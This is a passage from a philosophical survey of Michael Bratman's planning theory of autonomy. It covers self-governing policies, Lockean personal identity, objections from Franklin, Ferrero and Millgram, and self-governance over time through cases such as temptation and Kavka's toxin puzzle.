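Watson objected to Frankfurt that second-order desires are only more desires. This objection would apply to Nadia if she had no policy, but wanted revenge and also wanted not to act on that desire. The second desire is about the first, but that does not make it any more her own view. A man whose father despised idleness, for example, may want never to act on his desire to rest, yet experience this second-order desire as his father's voice. A third desire would not help. If we say instead that the man himself takes sides, we seem to have put a little person inside his head, whose choices we would then have to explain.

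Bratman therefore wants an attitude whose authority comes from its function in a person's life, so that nothing else has to approve it. Being a plan is not enough to give an attitude this authority. Hinchman (2017) points out in *What on Earth Was I Thinking* that an unwilling addict can plan. We can imagine him saving money all week and arranging to meet a dealer on Friday, while wishing he would do neither. Hinchman concludes that a person can have stable intentions without the resulting action being fully attributable to him. Bratman can agree, since an arrangement to meet a dealer is not a policy about what to count as a reason.

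The authority of self-governing policies depends, for Bratman, on a theory of personal identity that descends from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. Locke held that a woman is the same person as a certain girl forty years ago if her consciousness extends back to what the girl did and thought, as it does when she remembers it. Later Lockeans count other psychological links as well as memory. Bratman's argument then goes roughly like this:

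1. Psychological links between different times make someone the same person over time.
2. Plans and policies have the function of organizing a person's thought and action over time, and they do this partly by creating and supporting such links.
3. Self-governing policies do this especially widely, because they affect what a person treats as a reason in many different decisions.
4. So when these policies guide a person, the guidance comes from attitudes that help to make her one person over time. This is why it counts as her own guidance.

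The second step raises a question, since beliefs and desires can also last for decades. Bratman distinguishes such continuity from connections, in which attitudes or actions at different times refer to one another. A man may have liked chocolate since he was six, but his liking for it on Monday does not refer to his liking for it on Tuesday. A memory, by contrast, refers to an earlier experience as one's own. Plans similarly refer to later actions. Marta's decision last autumn referred to a kind of action that includes her work this Saturday, and on Saturday she understands her work as carrying out that decision. Her policies persist, as a liking for chocolate may, but they also connect the occasions on which she follows them.

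Policies can conflict, and then it is not clear which of them has authority. Nadia might also have a policy, learned from her family, of never letting an insult go unanswered. Bratman therefore adds that a policy speaks for a person only if she is satisfied with it. The term comes from Frankfurt, who explained satisfaction as the absence of restlessness or resistance. For Bratman, roughly, Nadia is satisfied with her policy on revenge if no other self-governing policy of hers conflicts with it in a way that undermines its organizing role. Because her longing to get even is not a policy, it does not prevent her from being satisfied.

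Franklin (2016), in *Bratman on Identity over Time and Identification at a Time*, describes Bratman's preliminary proposal that a decision is a person's own when a desire causes it, she has a self-governing policy of treating that desire as a reason in the reasoning that moves her, and she is satisfied with that policy. Bratman later allowed some attitudes that are not strictly intentions, which he called quasi-policies, to play the same role. Someone's ideal of being a good citizen, for example, may lead her to give weight to some desires and discount others. She can fall short of this ideal without the inconsistency of acting against a policy.

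### Doubts about deliberation and value

When people deliberate, they usually think about their options and not about their desires. This was a familiar complaint against Frankfurt, and it also applies to Bratman if self-governing policies are about desires. Bratman discusses two ways someone bent on revenge might reason. She might begin with the thought that she desires revenge, or with the thought that revenge is a justifying consideration. In both cases she adds that a certain action would promote revenge, concludes that she has a reason to act, and acts. Bratman claims that a self-governing policy can account for both pieces of reasoning. But a person who begins with revenge itself has not mentioned her desires, so it is not obvious how a policy about them could apply.

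Bratman replies that the policy has already shaped the person's deliberation in the background, by giving her a framework in which revenge counts as a justification. Gaitán Torres finds this unsatisfactory because Bratman also maintains that these policies work reflectively, through the person's recognition that a desire or its object falls under the policy. If she does not have the policy in mind while she deliberates, this recognition is missing. Then either much ordinary deliberation is not autonomous, or Bratman has to give up part of his account of how policies contribute to autonomy.

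Bratman could probably give up explicit recognition without much damage to his theory. Nadia doesn't have to rehearse her policy every time she follows it, any more than an experienced driver has to remind herself to stop at red lights. It may be enough that the policy shapes what she considers and that she would recognize it if someone asked. The mismatch between desires and their objects is a bigger problem. If Nadia's policy is only to ignore her desire, it doesn't seem to exclude the thought that her colleague deserves to suffer. She could extend the policy to that thought, and one of Bratman's formulations does mention the objects of desires as well as the desires. But the more policies about objects can do, the less the theory needs a hierarchy of attitudes about desires.

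Another difficulty concerns people whose policies conflict with their judgments about value. A policy can clearly go beyond such judgments, as it does for Sartre's young man, but it is harder to see how it can rationally go against them. Suppose a father believes that the welfare of two strangers' children objectively matters more than his own child's, yet has a policy of giving his own child's welfare more weight. He values his child more, as most parents do, and we would not usually call him irrational. But if his policy is simply a rule for weighing considerations, he appears to be giving them weights that he himself thinks are wrong.

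The father has a fairly good answer. He may believe that a parent ought to favor his own child, even if something else matters more from an impartial point of view, and then his policy agrees with his judgment about what he should do. But a person's policy can also conflict with her judgment. Nadia might conclude that her policy on revenge has made her too lenient toward bullies, and that she should take some of her resentment seriously, but still keep the policy. It doesn't conflict with her other policies, so she is satisfied with it in Bratman's sense, but it is doubtful that it still expresses her view. Bratman could require that a policy not conflict with the person's considered judgments, but this would bring his theory closer to Watson's, and he would have to explain why the judgments don't have authority on their own.

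### Whether authority can rest on personal identity

Franklin's first complaint is that Bratman's account requires a disputed psychological theory of personal identity. Some philosophers think that a person is a living animal, and that she stays the same person as long as the animal survives, whatever happens to her plans. Franklin calls it "a precarious route" to rest one controversial theory on another. Brent (2018), in a review of the collection *Rational and Social Agency*, takes Bratman to assume that a person is identical with a system of connected mental states. Brent suggests that she could instead be a physical object that has those states, and that Bratman could drop his assumption without positing a little person in the head. Franklin notes, however, that Bratman denies trying to reduce a person to her mental states.

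A defender of Bratman could argue that even if a person is an animal, she still has to organize her thought and action over many years, and she does much of this through policies. Perhaps this is enough to explain why they count as her standpoint. This weaker claim avoids the dispute about identity, but it gives up the most distinctive part of Bratman's answer to Watson, which is that policies speak for a person because they help to make her the same person over time. Without that step, we need another explanation of why organizing someone's life should give an attitude authority over it, since an obsession can organize a life too.

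In his main argument, Franklin grants that the Lockean theory is true. He sets two tests for any theory that explains self-determined decisions by attitudes with which a person is identified. She must not be alienated from any such attitude, and one must lie behind every decision that is truly her own. Franklin argues that Bratman's theory cannot pass both. An unwilling addict's desire for cocaine can support Lockean links across time, but the addict is alienated from it. So an attitude cannot have authority just because it helps connect a person's life over time. The requirement of satisfaction might solve this problem, but Franklin thinks it excludes too many decisions.

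Franklin supports this with the case of Kevin, who cares about both philosophy and his family and is torn over how to spend the summer. In a moment of awakening, Kevin judges that it would be best to devote the summer to his family, and decides to do so. The decision seems to be his own, but Bratman's theory requires him to have been identified with its motive beforehand, when he was still torn. Franklin adds that it doesn't help to say that Kevin takes sides in the act of deciding, because the theory is supposed to explain his decision by attitudes he already had.

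Kevin's case is effective against the claim that all self-governed decisions come from settled policies, but less so against a more modest theory. Bratman allows that more than one psychological structure might make self-governance possible, and he could say that his own is sufficient without being necessary. The addict would then be Franklin's more serious case, because it challenges sufficiency. Bratman can answer that a craving links different times but does not have the function of organizing what the addict thinks and does. This answer depends on the idea of organization rather than on links alone, since memories also link different times, and nobody supposes that a man's vivid memory of a humiliation settles where he stands on anything.

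Some critics accept that identity over time is relevant but draw other conclusions from it. Franklin cites Agnieszka Jaworska, who adopts Bratman's strategy but argues that what a person cares about has authority, so that small children and people with Alzheimer's disease can have a standpoint too. Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, argues that a person's life needs unity and integration, as well as continuity, for her to share a practical standpoint with herself at other times. Unity and integration develop together with the shared standpoint, rather than coming first and producing it. If Ferrero is right, facts about identity cannot explain the authority of policies in the way Bratman wanted, because the kind of identity that matters already includes a shared standpoint.

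Elijah Millgram questions whether people need this much continuity. In an essay that Brent discusses, he considers a Jewish academic in 1930s Germany whose settled plans were made for a world that was disappearing. Millgram argues that plans and policies suit fairly predictable surroundings. When these collapse, a person may have to move into a new way of life, and boredom or frustration may guide her better than any policy she has. Bratman answers that the move is self-governed, and not merely lucky, only if some stable, plan-like intention guides it. This is plausible for someone with a general policy of protecting her family, which could survive the loss of her career and country, but less so for someone who acts well in a situation that none of her policies covers.

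### Having a policy and living by it

Plans and policies matter in Bratman's theory for what they do over time, so it looks like a plan-structure view. But an attitude can have a function before it has done anything. A new smoke alarm has the function of warning of fires even if the building has never had one. In the same way, from the moment Nadia adopts a policy, it might have the function of organizing her life over many years.

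There are therefore two ways to read the 2007 theory, which we can call the role reading and the track-record reading. On the role reading, a policy speaks for a person if she has it now, is satisfied with it and acts under its guidance. It must be the kind of attitude that organizes a life over time, but it need not have organized anything itself yet. On the track-record reading, the policy must actually have connected some of her decisions at different times.

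Suppose that Nadia adopts her policy on revenge at nine in the morning and the committee's request arrives five minutes later. On the role reading, she can govern herself when she sets her anger aside and writes a fair report. On the track-record reading she cannot, at least not by virtue of this policy, because it has had no time to connect anything. Now suppose that an exact duplicate of Nadia, as she was after years of following the policy, came into existence this morning. The duplicate has the same policy and the same apparent memories of keeping it. The two women seem equally autonomous on the role reading, but they are not on the track-record reading, because the duplicate has never followed a policy.

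The track-record reading makes the theory a plan-structure view. The role reading makes it a snapshot theory, provided that a policy's role depends only on how it would now tend to affect thought and action. This is so even if the policy's function refers to other times. It might not be so if a policy's function depended on its history, but Bratman does not seem to mean function in that sense. He explains the role of plans by how they work in a person's psychology, not by how people came to have such attitudes.

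Bratman's wording mostly favors the role reading. In a passage that Verrucci quotes from *Structures of Agency*, Bratman writes that attitudes "whose role it is to structure the agent's life over time" substantially shape where a person stands at a time. He thus explains where she stands at a single time by the role of her attitudes. Franklin understands him the same way, as basing a person's identification at a time on her identity over time. Bratman later developed a separate account of self-governance over time, which also suggests that the earlier theory was about self-governance at a moment.

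The same passage, however, gives the track-record reading some support. Bratman describes the role as one of "supporting and constituting" the structures that are central to a person's persistence. A policy that Nadia adopted five minutes ago may be ready to support such structures, but it hardly constitutes one yet. The Lockean argument also gives this reading some support. If policies have authority because they help to make someone one person over time, it is natural to ask whether a particular policy has done so. The connections that Bratman describes also require an earlier attitude or act as well as a later one, since Marta can carry out last autumn's decision only if she made one.

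On the track-record reading, however, nobody could govern herself by a policy the first time she followed it, and we would have to say how many times were enough. Yet people do sometimes change their lives by a single decision, and the first thing they do afterward may be as much their own as anything they do later. The role reading avoids this problem, but it has trouble with someone who sincerely adopts a new policy every morning and drops it by evening. His life has almost no organization, even though each of his policies is of a kind that normally organizes a life. One could say that attitudes that never last are not really policies, but then we have to look at more than one day to find out whether he has any.

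For a track record to support a policy's authority, the policy must also have helped guide the person's decisions. Verrucci describes an objection from Ferrero about a person who decides afresh each time to go along with her earlier plans, for reasons specific to that occasion. Someone might refuse every chance of revenge for twenty years because each time it seemed too risky. Her conduct would look the same as Nadia's, but no policy would connect her decisions.

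*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) groups Bratman with Frankfurt as a structural theorist and contrasts them with procedural theorists such as Christman and Mele. This grouping fits the role reading well, but it doesn't matter on either reading whether Nadia adopted her policy because of a lost friendship or because of a hypnotist.

Bratman's clearest remarks about origins come from his exchange with Fischer and Ravizza about responsibility in 2000. He imagined that a neurosurgeon, without his knowledge or consent, gave him a new and harmonious hierarchy of desires, whose continued presence was strongly responsive to reasons. As Fischer and Ravizza quote him, he accepted that we could criticize the surgeon morally, but denied it followed that "she has not caused there to be a responsible agent." He also suggested that our verdict may depend on what reasons are. The surgeon's tampering with a person's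 ends is troubling if all reasons derive from those ends, but if reasons are objective, a person who responds to them well may be responsible however she came to do so. Fischer and Ravizza reply that the right sort of history matters even then. Bratman's remarks are cautious and were not about autonomy, but they suggest that he did not think a strange origin was enough by itself to disqualify a person's attitudes.

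## What self-government over a stretch of time requires

Bratman's theory of policies is mostly about where a person stands at a particular time. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) asks what it takes for someone to govern herself over a month or a year. He starts by requiring that she govern herself at each relevant time and that her plans at those times connect as they do when someone carries out a planned activity. Because these two requirements can conflict, he argues that she also needs a concern for governing herself over time.

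Bratman has in mind people who are carrying out a plan. When somebody scratches an itch without thinking, she has no extended activity to govern, so he thinks the question of whether she governs herself over time doesn't clearly arise.

### Governing oneself and managing oneself

According to Bratman, a person governs herself at a single time if her standpoint guides her choice and is coherent enough to give her a clear answer about what to do. This time can be a short interval, lasting roughly as long as she keeps the same concerns and plans, does not reconsider them, and has no plan that calls for one step now and another a little later. Marta's half hour of sanding the hull might be one such interval, and her varnishing afterward another.

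A person can get what she planned without meeting this requirement, as Ulysses does when he is tied to the mast. Bratman calls this successful self-management but not self-governance over time, even over the whole voyage, because the ropes prevent Ulysses from governing himself while the Sirens sing.

Bratman compares this requirement to the rule that a rational plan must consist of steps that will be rational to take at the time. For example, it makes no sense for a runner to plan a twenty-mile run for Sunday if she expects that running will be unreasonable then. Similarly, self-governance over a period must include self-governance at the relevant times within it. But the planning rule is a standard for planning well, whereas the requirement that Ulysses fails is part of what self-governance over time is.

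The requirement seems right for a man who signs himself into a locked clinic and spends the next week demanding to be let out. His plan is working, but he is hardly governing himself that week. The requirement would be too strict if it covered every moment, since a woman who has arranged to have an operation doesn't lose control of her life when the anesthetic takes effect. Presumably it applies only when a person makes choices that bear on her plan. The sleeping patient makes no such choices, but Ulysses does when he tries to go to the Sirens, though his own precautions stop him.

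### Why the moments have to connect

A person can govern himself at every moment without governing himself over time, as we saw with the man who alternated between medicine and carpentry. Bratman writes that self-governance over time is "not merely a concatenation" of self-governance at successive times. It also requires the links that make a series of actions into one activity, such as those between Rosa's decision to apply to nursing school and the form she filled in on Friday. A list of her intentions at each moment would not show these links.

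These links can exist at one level of a plan and not at another. In Bratman's example, a law student begins by concentrating on criminal law and then switches to tort law. She keeps her plan to earn a degree but changes her plan for how to do it. If she has learned something that gives her a conclusive reason to switch, keeping to criminal law would be mere stubbornness. She would not be governing herself at that point, so staying could not satisfy both requirements. When she switches, her continuing plan to earn the degree supports her self-governance over time.

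Now suppose she had no such reason and could have continued with criminal law while governing herself at every step. Bratman says the change then makes her somewhat less self-governing over time, even though she still graduates. Self-governance over time therefore comes in degrees. This rule about lower-level plans also applies to people who drift from project to project without finishing anything. Almost any of them could claim to be following a plan to do something worthwhile with their lives, but such a plan does not make up for breaks they could have avoided.

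Sartre's young man, who has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, shows how someone can govern himself at each time but not over time. Bratman supposes that the young man first decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Both times he regards the options as non-comparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. If they were equal, any small advantage would settle the matter, but hearing that the Free French had slightly better food would not settle it for him.

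The young man can stand behind each decision taken alone, because each time he acts on a value that is important to him and that he doesn't think anything outweighs. But when he changes from one decision to the other, he breaks the connections that would have made his actions parts of a single planned activity. Bratman calls this shuffling. The young man may have a general plan to take his duties of loyalty seriously that survives the change. But he could have kept to his decision about his mother and governed himself throughout, so by the rule about lower-level plans his shuffling still counts against him.

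Sartre would have rejected this, since he held that a past resolution has no power over a person who must now choose. *Rational Planning Agency* disputes that claim and defends a "modest plan conservatism", on which earlier decisions carry some weight but do not bind us absolutely. Bratman still takes the challenge seriously. In *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, a lecture series that led to the essay, Bratman (2016) asks why giving plans a special stability is not "a kind of bad faith", Sartre's term for hiding from oneself that one is free to choose.

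Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, replying to an earlier essay of Bratman's, argues that shuffling need not threaten self-governance. If the young man has found work near his mother and learned how to look after her, staying may now be the better option, and he has an ordinary reason not to leave. If the choice is still open after he takes all this into account, Ferrero argues, he has adequate grounds for either option. Staying only because of the effort he has already spent would be the sunk-cost fallacy. Constant shuffling would waste a great deal of time and energy, which may be a good reason for a general policy against it, but this doesn't show that something goes wrong each time somebody changes her mind.

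Ferrero's argument is more convincing about rationality than about self-governance. The young man may be perfectly rational when he leaves to fight, but he has still abandoned a plan without finding anything wrong with it. How much this matters probably depends on what he does next. If he fights for the next four years, he has governed himself over most of that period, and only the abandoned plan counts against him. If he changes his mind every few weeks, he never carries out anything he decides. Since Bratman allows for degrees, he can treat the single change as a small loss of self-governance and the constant changes as a large one.

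### The argument Bratman gives up

It remains to explain why the links typical of planned activity should be the ones that self-governance requires. Bratman first considers an argument from the function of intentions, which he had favored in earlier work:

1. Intentions have the function of settling practical questions, in a way that supports the links between times that are typical of planned activity.
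2. The links that belong to a planning agent's self-governance over time are those that result when her plans carry out their functions over time.
3. So the links that belong to her self-governance over time include those typical of planned activity.

The second step adapts an idea from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. He suggested that the psychological continuity in Lockean theories of identity is simply the result of a person's mental states working as they normally do over time. For example, beliefs normally last and lead to further beliefs.

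Bratman no longer finds this argument conclusive because its first step is open to a challenge, which he credits to Ferrero. Intentions may have the more limited function of supporting these links only while the person judges that the balance of reasons strongly favors her plan. If a hotel holds a room only until six o'clock, its booking system hasn't broken down when someone else gets the room at seven. Similarly, if the young man's intention to stay with his mother was never supposed to last without strong reasons, it hasn't failed in its function when he drops it.

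Insisting that intentions have the wider function would assume what the argument was supposed to prove. Shuffling matters when the reasons do not strongly favor either option, so a defender of the first step would have to show that intentions have the function of lasting in those cases too. It is hard to see how the usual facts about what plans do for us could show this, so Bratman looks for another reason to value the links themselves.

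### Acting together with oneself

Bratman thinks a person's actions at different times can fit together much as the actions of several people do when they share an intention. He still believes that she is one person throughout, not literally a series of different agents.

This differs from the philosopher Edward McClennen's proposal that a person makes a bargain with her later self. In a real bargain, each side can respond if the other breaks it. But by the time a person has to keep yesterday's agreement, her earlier self is no longer there to object or retaliate.

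Bratman's theory of shared intention tries to explain how acting together differs from merely coping with other people. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) borrows an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, in which strangers on a crowded sidewalk constantly respond to one another to avoid bumping into each other, but are not walking together. By contrast, when two people share an intention to travel to Boston, each of them intends the joint trip, and their intentions are connected in five ways.

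To find the same connections within one person, Bratman describes someone who expects to be short of time at an interview this evening and decides beforehand how to answer certain questions. Rosa, for example, might have an interview for nursing school and decide that morning to answer a question about her poor grades briefly, then talk about her hospital work.

| Condition | Two people traveling to Boston | Rosa and her interview |
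|---|---|---|
| **Interlocking intentions** | Each intends that they go partly because the other also intends it. Neither plans to get the other there in the trunk of a car. | In the morning, she intends to give the answer by way of the intention she will have that evening. In the evening, she intends to follow through on her morning decision. |
| **Responsiveness and meshing sub-plans** | Each adjusts to what the other is doing, and they make detailed plans that are compatible. | In the morning, she intends her later choices to fit the details she has already worked out. In the evening, she fills in the rest so that it does fit. |
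| **Interdependence** | Each will keep the intention only if the other does, and both are aware of this. | Her morning intention depends on her expecting to keep it. In the evening, she may know that she would not have this intention without her earlier decision. |
| **Expected success** | Each believes that they will get there if both keep their intentions. | At both times, she believes that she will give the answer if her intention lasts. |
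| **Openness** | Each is in a position to know all of this. | At every stage, she can know that she has met the conditions so far and expect to go on meeting them. |

Rosa does not have to think any of these thoughts explicitly. Bratman says the same about people who act together. They may consciously intend only to paint the house or play the quartet, while the more complicated parts of their intentions show in how they adjust to one another and in their annoyance with themselves when they get in each other's way. Rosa's morning decision affects what she does in the evening by lasting through the day, shaping what she thinks about and then becoming an intention to give the answer now. It does not, in Bratman's image, reach out a "ghostly hand" in the evening and move her.

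The comparison is limited because influence within one life runs only forward. Two travelers can affect each other. If one wants to leave early, the other can agree, complain or cancel the trip. Rosa's morning decision affects what she does in the evening, but nothing she does in the evening can change that decision. In the morning, she can only anticipate the evening and plan for it. Bratman therefore calls the comparison partial and claims only a partial equivalent of interdependence.

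He reduces the difference with the example of a cathedral that several generations build. The earlier masons influence the later ones, but not the reverse. If we are willing to say that they all built the cathedral together, then acting together does not require influence in both directions. The earlier masons presumably expected successors and laid foundations for a tower they would never see, and their successors saw themselves as completing the same building. It therefore seems natural to call this a shared project, rather than to say that the later masons only finished what others had left behind. Rosa at the earlier time is related to Rosa at the later time in much the same way.

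Bratman also denies that acting together always creates obligations. He imagines a quartet whose members have all been reading Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness, and insist that they owe each other nothing. They can still play well together because their intentions fit together and each musician responds to the others. It would be strange to say that Rosa owes it to her morning self to give the answer she chose, and on Bratman's account she can act together with herself without owing herself anything. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, discuss the worry that someone who follows an earlier decision is taking orders from an earlier self. Bratman's comparison replaces that picture with one of a person acting together with herself.

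The argument still has a gap, because Bratman presents his five conditions as sufficient for acting together, not necessary, and admits that there may be weaker ways of doing so. Even if a person lacks similar links within herself, she may still act together with herself in some weaker way. This gap may not matter much for shuffling. If two friends share a house, and one spends Monday putting up a wall that the other takes down on Tuesday because each prefers a different layout and gives no weight to the other's plan, no plausible theory would say that they are renovating the house together. The young man who keeps reversing his decisions treats his own earlier plans much as the friends treat each other's.

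Besides the links, Bratman's account requires the person to govern herself at each time. Without this, acting together may not amount to governing, since soldiers can act together under somebody else's command. If two people each make their own decisions about a trip and their decisions fit together in these ways, it makes sense to say that they are running the trip. The comparison with shared action is probably most useful for explaining why we care about the links. Bratman thinks that acting together with oneself is a more basic kind of unity than having a good story that connects the parts of one's life. A novelist could tell a gripping story about a man who changed sides every month.

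### One glass of wine

The two requirements conflict when a person is tempted. Suppose Daniel knows he will want to drink heavily at a party tonight. In the morning, he thinks this would be a bad idea, given what matters to him, so he resolves to have only one glass. He also knows that at the party he will temporarily judge it better to drink more, and that he will regret it afterward if he does.

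If Daniel keeps his resolution, he acts against what he judges best at the time, which normally looks like a failure to govern himself at that time. If he drinks more, he breaks with his earlier plan and fails to govern himself over time. He seems to fail either way, yet most of us would regard someone who resists temptation by willpower as a central example of a person in charge of himself.

Daniel might avoid the problem by betting a friend that he will have only one glass, so that drinking more becomes too expensive. He might also refuse to reopen the question at the party. The philosopher Richard Holton emphasizes the second method, and Bratman agrees that it is often sensible. But sometimes people who have made no bet do reconsider, and still seem able to resist temptation.

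Daniel could also notice that his judgment at the party differs from his judgments before and after it, and correct it as the odd one out. Bratman doubts that this is enough. At the party, Daniel thinks those other judgments are mistaken, so he may see no reason to move closer to them. The method also gives no role to his resolution, since he could reason the same way if he had never made one. It would not help Sartre's young man either, because his judgment of his options never changes.

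Bratman once suggested that in such cases the resolution, not the current judgment, represents where the person stands. He now thinks this needs more support, because it is hard to say why the resolution should take priority if a resolution and a judgment are all we have to go on. Something else in Daniel's standpoint at the party must give the resolution its importance, and Bratman proposes that it is an end, meaning something a person cares about for its own sake. Ends are less demanding than intentions, because people often have ends they know they cannot all achieve.

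Daniel could value being steadfast, as Jordan Howard Sobel suggested. But Bratman worries that this would be a concern for keeping one's mind tidy, and it is unclear why that should matter so much. Daniel could instead want to keep his earlier efforts from being wasted, an end that Thomas Kelly has defended. This makes sense if Daniel has already paid for a course to help him drink less, but if he only made up his mind over breakfast, there are no earlier efforts to waste.

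Bratman concludes that the end must be self-governance over time. Daniel cares about running his own life across the day, and keeping his resolution would be part of doing so. This end involves consistency between his morning and his evening, but it also seems worth wanting.

### How the end works and when it fails

Once Daniel's standpoint includes this end, it can support a different choice. At the party, his other concerns favor another glass, but his concern for governing himself over time favors stopping, because he resolved to stop. If that concern is important enough to him, his standpoint as a whole now favors stopping. He can then keep his resolution and still act in agreement with his standpoint at the time. His judgment may also change, since he judges his options in light of what matters to him, including governing himself.

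Bratman's end of self-governance over time applies only when a person is carrying out a plan and his standpoint at the time would support a choice that also preserves the links with the rest of that plan. It differs from wanting as much self-governance as possible, which would give Daniel a reason never to take a nap.

It is also reflexive, because the standpoint in question includes this very end. The condition is much like that of a donor who will give a hundred dollars to repair a roof if there will be enough money for the repair with hers included. She can add up the sum before she gives anything. In the same way, it can be true that Daniel's standpoint would favor stopping if his concern for self-governance were taken into account, and then that concern counts in favor of stopping. This is not circular, because the concern doesn't have to support stopping already for the condition to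 be met.

Sartre's young man needs less from the end, because his standpoint already gives some support to staying with his mother, so he can keep to his decision without acting against his judgment. The end adds a consideration in favor of staying. This may not settle the question, since non-comparable options can remain non-comparable when one improves slightly. But he governs himself over time as well as at each moment only if he stays.

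Other concerns can outweigh a person's concern for self-governance over time. Daniel might meet a friend at the party whom he hasn't seen for twenty years, and decide that a long evening of drinking with her matters more to him than his resolution. He may be governing himself as he pours the second glass, but he is not carrying out his morning plan, and Bratman does not claim that he is. People sometimes decisively reject an old plan, and a theory that did not allow this would be much too rigid.

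On this account, whether willpower counts as self-governance depends on how much a person cares about governing himself. Suppose another guest forces himself to stop at one glass, although he puts no value on self-governance over time and everything else he cares about favors drinking more. On Bratman's theory, he is not governing himself at that time, because his standpoint doesn't support what he does. That may be correct, since he could be acting from habit or stubbornness, though from the outside he would look just like Daniel.

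A more serious question is whether people have this end. Bratman infers that they do, because this would best explain how people can govern themselves when temptations are everywhere. Millgram, in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of the 2018 book that includes the essay, finds this hard to believe. Romance novels and thrillers suggest to him that many people long to be swept away by uncontrollable passions or urgent events. People also have children and take jobs with unpredictable employers, although both make planning harder, and they use mobile phones to rearrange their days almost by the minute. Millgram concludes that self-governance is at most a low priority for most people, well below convenience.

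Some of this evidence is weak. A reader of thrillers may not want to live in one, and raising a child is among the longest plans most people carry out, however often it disrupts their other plans. People can also accept much disorder in small matters while caring deeply about finishing what is important to them. Still, Millgram is right that Bratman's inference doesn't show how strong the end is, and the solution to Daniel's problem depends on its strength. Millgram notes that Bratman at one point restricts his discussion to people who care about self-governance. For those who don't, Bratman has not shown that resisting temptation is a way of governing oneself.

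Other critics accept more of Bratman's picture but dispute his use of it to explain rationality. He hopes to explain why it is irrational, on each particular occasion, to have inconsistent plans or to drop a plan for no reason, by arguing that such failures undermine self-governance. Tenenbaum (2021), in *On self-governance over time*, accepts this explanation for a single time but doubts that any idea of self-governance over time can play the same role. Shemmer (2025), in *Synchronic Plan Rationality*, argues that the explanation fails even for a single time, at least as an account of why we should be consistent on every occasion. Even if these objections to his theory of rationality succeed, Bratman could still be right about what it takes to govern oneself over time.

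### Regret and the end of a plan

If caring about self-governance can give Daniel a reason to refuse wine he wants, it might also seem to give people reasons to do absurd things merely because they decided to. Bratman tests this with a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A woman will receive a large reward on Tuesday if, on Monday, she decides to drink a disgusting toxin on Wednesday. She gets the money whether or not she later drinks it. Suppose she manages to decide and gets the money. Drinking the toxin on Wednesday would connect perfectly with her earlier plan, but it seems wrong to say that she needs to drink it to govern herself.

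Bratman allowed that the end of self-governance over time can outweigh Daniel's desire for more wine, and he sees no principled reason why it should always lose to a desire not to be sick. So instead of saying that avoiding sickness matters more to the woman, he looks at what each person would think afterward. She would regret on Thursday having drunk the toxin, but Daniel would not regret having stopped at one glass. Bratman thinks that a plan often extends beyond the last action it calls for, to a point he calls "plan's end", when the person looks back on what she did. Daniel's restraint fits both his earlier resolution and his later view of it, while drinking the toxin would fit what the woman intended on Monday but not how she would see it on Thursday.

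This gives the right answers, though the explanation is less secure. People seldom make plans that mention how they will feel about having carried them out, so one could suspect Bratman of broadening the content of plans only to include the regret his account needs. His proposal is more natural given why people make such plans. Daniel resolved to have one glass partly because of how he would feel the next day, so his resolution is already partly about the next day. The woman wanted to be richer at the end of the week, and being sick on Wednesday doesn't contribute to that.

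Bratman also doesn't make it entirely clear whether actual or expected regret matters. He mostly refers to the regret that a person can anticipate, but he also says that the connections must extend to the plan's end. If actual regret counts, an unexpected change of heart tomorrow could mean that Daniel does not govern himself tonight. If only expected regret counts, he can know at the party whether he does. In *Planning, time, and self-governance*, a set of replies to critics, Bratman maintains that valuing self-governance over time need not allow us to create reasons out of nothing by making decisions.

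### What the model leaves out

The model of self-governance over time requires that plans connect over time, so it cannot be read as a snapshot theory, as Bratman's earlier theory of policies can. A guest who only seemed to remember making Daniel's resolution might govern himself at the party, but he would not meet this requirement, because he would not be carrying out an earlier decision.

It is not a historical theory either, because none of its conditions concerns where the plans first came from. Rosa's interview meets the five conditions because of how her morning and evening intentions relate to each other, whatever first made her want to become a nurse. A person's standpoint has to be coherent and guide her choices, but Bratman says nothing about how she acquired it. Even the concern for self-governance could have come from strict parents, or from a manipulator who wanted her to be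 reliable.

Bratman's response to one objection supports this reading. Agnes Callard and Jennifer Morton pointed out that a failure of self-governance can lead to changes that later help a person govern herself over time. For example, a man might sign up for a carpentry course while too drunk to know what he is doing, discover that he loves the work and spend ten years building up a workshop. Bratman answers that the man's self-governance over time begins after the failure, and that we could date it from the failure itself only "by courtesy". He does not suggest that the bad beginning makes the ten years any less self-governed.

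Bratman says he is looking for a kind of psychological functioning that *ensures* a planning agent's self-governance over time. If his conditions do ensure it, nothing further is needed, and a woman who meets them governs herself even if somebody else planted her first plan. A historical theorist could reply that Bratman wasn't thinking about hypnotists and surgeons, and that his silence about origins doesn't commit him to anything. But to avoid the conclusion, Bratman would have to add a condition about origins or claim less for the conditions he has.

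## Whether following an earlier decision is still self-government

On Bratman's account, people who govern themselves over time carry out decisions they made earlier. Some philosophers have wondered how people can do this and still govern themselves when they act. Nefsky and Tenenbaum illustrate the problem with a woman who looks at a restaurant's menu online at breakfast and decides to have an avocado burrito there for lunch. When she hears the church bells ring noon, she walks to the restaurant and orders one.

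If Clara does this only because of her decision, without reconsidering, she seems merely to be obeying her earlier self. She could avoid this by always deciding afresh when the time comes, but then her decision at breakfast seems pointless, since at noon she will do whatever she judges best at noon. Nefsky and Tenenbaum call this the problem of diachronic autonomy. It matters to any theory on which plans contribute to autonomy, because the more a plan determines a person's later actions, the less she seems to control them herself.

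Philosophers who raise the problem usually conclude that decisions must put some rational pressure on us to follow through. David Velleman argues that our decisions must give our later selves reasons to act if we are to control our later behavior without taking control away from those selves. Sarah Paul looks for such a reason in cases where the options are equally good. If Clara decides on one restaurant but ends up at another she likes just as much, her lunch is no worse, but she now has evidence that her decisions don't determine what she does. With enough such evidence, she could no longer rely on her decisions when she needs them, for example to resist temptation or cooperate with someone.

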